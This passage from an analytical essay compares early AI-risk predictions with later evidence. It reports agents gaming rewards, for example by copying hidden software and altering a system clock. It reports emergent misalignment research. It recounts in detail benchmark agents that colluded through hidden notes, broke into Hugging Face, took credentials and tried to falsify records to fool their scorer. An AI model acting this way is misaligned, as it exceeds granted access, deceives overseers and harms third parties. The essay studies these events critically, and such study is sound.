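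MIRI had found similar loopholes in its formulas for a shutdown button. The advantage of the cleaning robot was that researchers could program such a penalty and watch how a learning system responded. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided small simulated worlds for tests of this kind. The agent sees a reward but not a second score, which records what the designers wanted. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed where the two scores differed. The researchers, who included Yudkowsky's earlier critic Shane Legg, had expected this because nothing in either program dealt with such problems. They had built the flaws into the worlds on purpose, so the failures are weak evidence of danger, but they were failures the field could measure.

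Several friendly AI ideas survived the change. Amodei and colleagues called the shutdown problem interesting in its own right and suggested making an agent uncertain about its reward, much as Yudkowsky had in 2001. Few people in machine learning adopted his demand for proof or his picture of a machine that rewrites its own source code.

### Cheating

The prediction that machines would meet a goal as written but defeat its purpose has held up best. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published an early example in December 2016. A program learning a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles to hit them again and again. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

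Unlike the boat program, which had no information that anybody wanted it to race, language models often know what people want. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models were aware that their users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

OpenAI gave examples from its own training in a technical report of August 2026. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post marked with a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set one. It discovered that it had full rights over the machine and used them to change the time. In each case the reward made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI had patched the vast majority of the cheats it had noticed, but when it reviewed the training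 runs behind one model, it found that cheating had increased as they went on.

Yann LeCun had argued that engineers would not be stupid enough to leave out obvious safeguards. Engineers did add safeguards, but the models found other ways to cheat. Cheating is hard to prevent partly because companies train on so many tasks that some are always broken, and partly because a clever shortcut is sometimes exactly what the user wants. These cases show the mechanism the community described, but not the disaster it expected. A program that copies an answer does little harm unless it can also do damage outside the test.

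### Narrow training, broad harm

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and no warning. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including answers in favor of enslaving people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

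As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but with users who explained that they needed it for a class on computer security. That copy changed little. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which apparently depended on the assistant deceiving its user.

The old texts had warned that developers might give an AI goals they did not intend, but none of them described anything like this result. Yudkowsky wrote on X that he would not have predicted it, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good traits become tangled up with one another. If training in one bad habit can spoil the rest of a model's behaviour, training in good habits might improve it. Such a link between traits fits badly with his 2009 picture of a mind that has every human value except one.

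Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this apparent recovery vanished when they controlled for response length. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activity inside a model before the narrow training helps to predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards, so part of the problem may exist before that training.

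The 20% figure also doesn't measure how the models misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models with nearly the same rate on Betley's eight questions and finds that they misbehave in quite different ways. Researchers have found similar internal patterns in separately trained models, and can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines whether the same components produce the behaviour in each model.

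Experiments can settle all of these disagreements, so Cegłowski's complaint that AI risk could not be studied by experiment no longer holds for this part of the subject.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026 companies were building agents as well as tools, as Yudkowsky had expected in his dispute with Karnofsky. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computers. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet.

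METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, wrote it. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on its servers, obtained internal passwords and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

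Broken tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

METR and OpenAI described the motive differently. OpenAI treated the attack as a search for solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read about the benchmark and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed this check, so they could simply have handed in the flags. (Words like "expected" refer here to what the agents wrote in their recorded reasoning.)

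The agents also gathered resources, as Omohundro had predicted. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents the goal of getting passwords, internet access or administrator rights, but they collected all three to pass a test. This is probably the best evidence so far for his prediction.

OpenAI's analysis also allows a less general explanation. Training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and for passing notes through unofficial channels, so they may have repeated what had worked before. Better training tasks might remove such a habit, but the behaviour will return in other forms if any capable planner would discover the same means. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. That shows how much the circumstances matter, although OpenAI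 had an interest in the result.

The prediction about self-protection was less accurate. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn something, and several of their runs ended early as a result. METR found a general inclination to help "peers". An agent that maximised only its own score would have had no reason to do this. However, the agents that recruited volunteers often picked those with little left to lose. A few agents declined to take part, including one that concluded the activity was malicious.

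Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine hides its intentions from people until nobody can stop it, did not happen either. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, but they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they discussed it openly in reasoning that people could read.

OpenAI had plenty of warnings. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, and before the end of that month an OpenAI team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to the message board that agents were using at the time, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down the shared store. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed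 several signs and failed to act on them. Pinker had expected gradual progress to give engineers time to learn from each version. In this case they had time but did not use it well.

METR's findings have limits, most of which it listed itself. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and noticed that its analysis often favored the agents. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that no other industry would call this independent. Another LessWrong commenter wrote that "what was predicted has been observed", but admitted he had not predicted details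 such as agents recruiting each other.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described her reaction in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and stolen some answers. Compared with the cheating of six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This figure is hard to interpret because there is no established scale for measuring progress from cheating to takeover. She also thought it likely that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Critics can check this prediction at the end of February 2027, though it is harder to observe whether agents have this ability than to observe an actual case.

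### Understanding and caring

The old predictions about language were much less accurate. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in science.

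Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, built a larger argument on this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But a superintelligence that understood them might lie about them or stay silent, and he argued that MIRI had also thought it very hard to obtain a function people could use, one that rates any outcome roughly as an ordinary person would. GPT-4 came close to providing that function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

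Barnett supported this with MIRI's own examples. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so badly at such a task. He argued that language models usually do what their users mean, and that MIRI should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

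MIRI's side replied that the genie knows but doesn't care. Soares said that the problem lay mostly in pointing a powerful mind at any target at all, and much less in choosing the target. A passage Barnett quotes from MIRI's technical agenda partly supports each side. It warns that a machine may work out what its makers intended and not pursue it, just as people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable do not give up contraceptives. It also calls it implausible that anyone could fully specify human intentions in writing, and proposes that machines learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats. So MIRI had named roughly the right method, but had given readers little reason to expect it to work so well so soon.

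The agents that attacked Hugging Face are good evidence for the reply. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet most of those that knew about it joined in. However, Barnett's claim was about what models usually do, and these agents were in an unusual situation, with impossible tasks and the safeguards off.

The danger also depends on how many plans a machine searches. Suppose a model usually rates plans accurately, but one plan in every thousand is a disaster that it rates as excellent. A person using it to choose among ten plans has about a 1% chance of encountering one of these disasters. A machine that searches a million plans will find about a thousand of them, and they may well be at the top of its list. A model that is accurate enough for everyday use may therefore be dangerous if a superintelligence takes its ratings as a goal. Nobody has been able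 to test this on a machine that strong, so Barnett has weakened the old argument about specifying values but not refuted it.

### Many firms and no explosion

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might pull far ahead of everyone else. Progress has instead come from a number of companies in the United States and China, which use similar methods, hire each other's staff and soon match each other's advances. Hanson was much closer to the truth on this, as was Hibbard, who had expected large organisations to own the most powerful AIs.

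According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Competition does not necessarily stop agents from cooperating. OpenAI's agents needed only notes to cooperate, not the proofs that FairBot requires. Most of them were copies of one model, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would do the same.

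Nobody has yet shown the self-sustaining acceleration that Good's argument requires. In July 2026 Sam Altman, by then head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk agreed (Fortune, 2026). Neither gave a measurement to support the claim. AI has improved quickly, but companies have also spent far more on chips and researchers, so the pace alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own improvement.

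METR's own investigation shows how much AI could speed up research by then, and what limited the gains. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they thought the work would have been completely infeasible in that time without it. But it also overlooked a large amount of data while making one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and its reports were so long and unclear that people struggled to check them. Thorstad expected slow steps like this checking to hold research back. That obstacle will disappear if machines learn to check work reliably too, so the prediction of an intelligence explosion has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

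### MIRI asks for a halt

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt work on the most advanced systems, whereas in 2004 Yudkowsky had not proposed stopping the researchers he feared. Later in 2024 MIRI parted with the team that had continued its mathematical research.

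Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). "It" is a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. They write less about the self-rewriting program of the early papers than about how companies now train AI. They argue that engineers grow such systems rather than design them, by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and that nobody can tell what the result will want. They mainly compare this training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. They propose banning anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

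The book became a bestseller, with endorsements from Stephen Fry, the actor, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Reviews were mixed. Clara Collier, in the magazine Asterisk, objected that the argument still needs a sudden jump in ability and that the authors barely defend this assumption. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, was more hostile and thought that such warnings help AI companies by exaggerating the power of their products.

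Collier's objection is the more serious, because it concerns the premise Hanson attacked in 2008. The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but a critic can reply that breeders have shaped dogs to suit people fairly well without understanding genetics. Emergent misalignment supports the authors in one respect, since training produced traits nobody had asked for, but it does not justify the certainty of their title.

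The change of strategy also affects the charge of paranoia, because a campaign for a worldwide halt needs many people to be alarmed, while a small institute that proves theorems needs only a few donors. It is also unclear what result could reassure an organisation that has decided research cannot succeed in time. But by July 2026, when employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for means to slow development, support for such means had spread well beyond MIRI. People can want those means without believing that everyone will otherwise die.

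### AI as a normal technology

The most influential recent alternative to MIRI's view comes from two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly however fast the technology improves. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they do not mean AI is unimportant.

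They also argued that the paperclip machine would never get far, because a system has to prove itself on less important decisions before anybody trusts it with important ones, and one that takes instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it had any power. That is a good description of how careful organisations adopt technology. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not earned anybody's trust. During a test meant to show what they could do, they took access that nobody had given them.

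An article from the University of Sydney gives a sceptical reading of that incident. It describes models that optimised for a test and found security holes in the process, and blames "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. It also argues that people see a mind at work because the systems produce fluent language, and that talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the machine. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write his company's account, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

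Most of this is compatible with METR's account. OpenAI gave its agents shared passwords and ignored alerts, and better security would very likely have prevented the break-in. MIRI had never thought that a dangerous machine had to be malicious. The two sides disagree about what will happen as the systems improve. If security improves as fast as the agents do, this was a familiar kind of industrial accident, but if it doesn't, the same behaviour will do more damage next time.

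Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Some people's claim that the affair was a marketing stunt is therefore unlikely to be true.

A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This offers a reason for the essay's appeal without answering it, although the rest of the reply does address its arguments. Scott Alexander made a better point in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He remembered sceptics who granted that AI might become powerful if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power. Companies then got it by ordinary means, so those sceptics were wrong about what was feasible. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since their forecast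 depends on how slowly people and institutions change.
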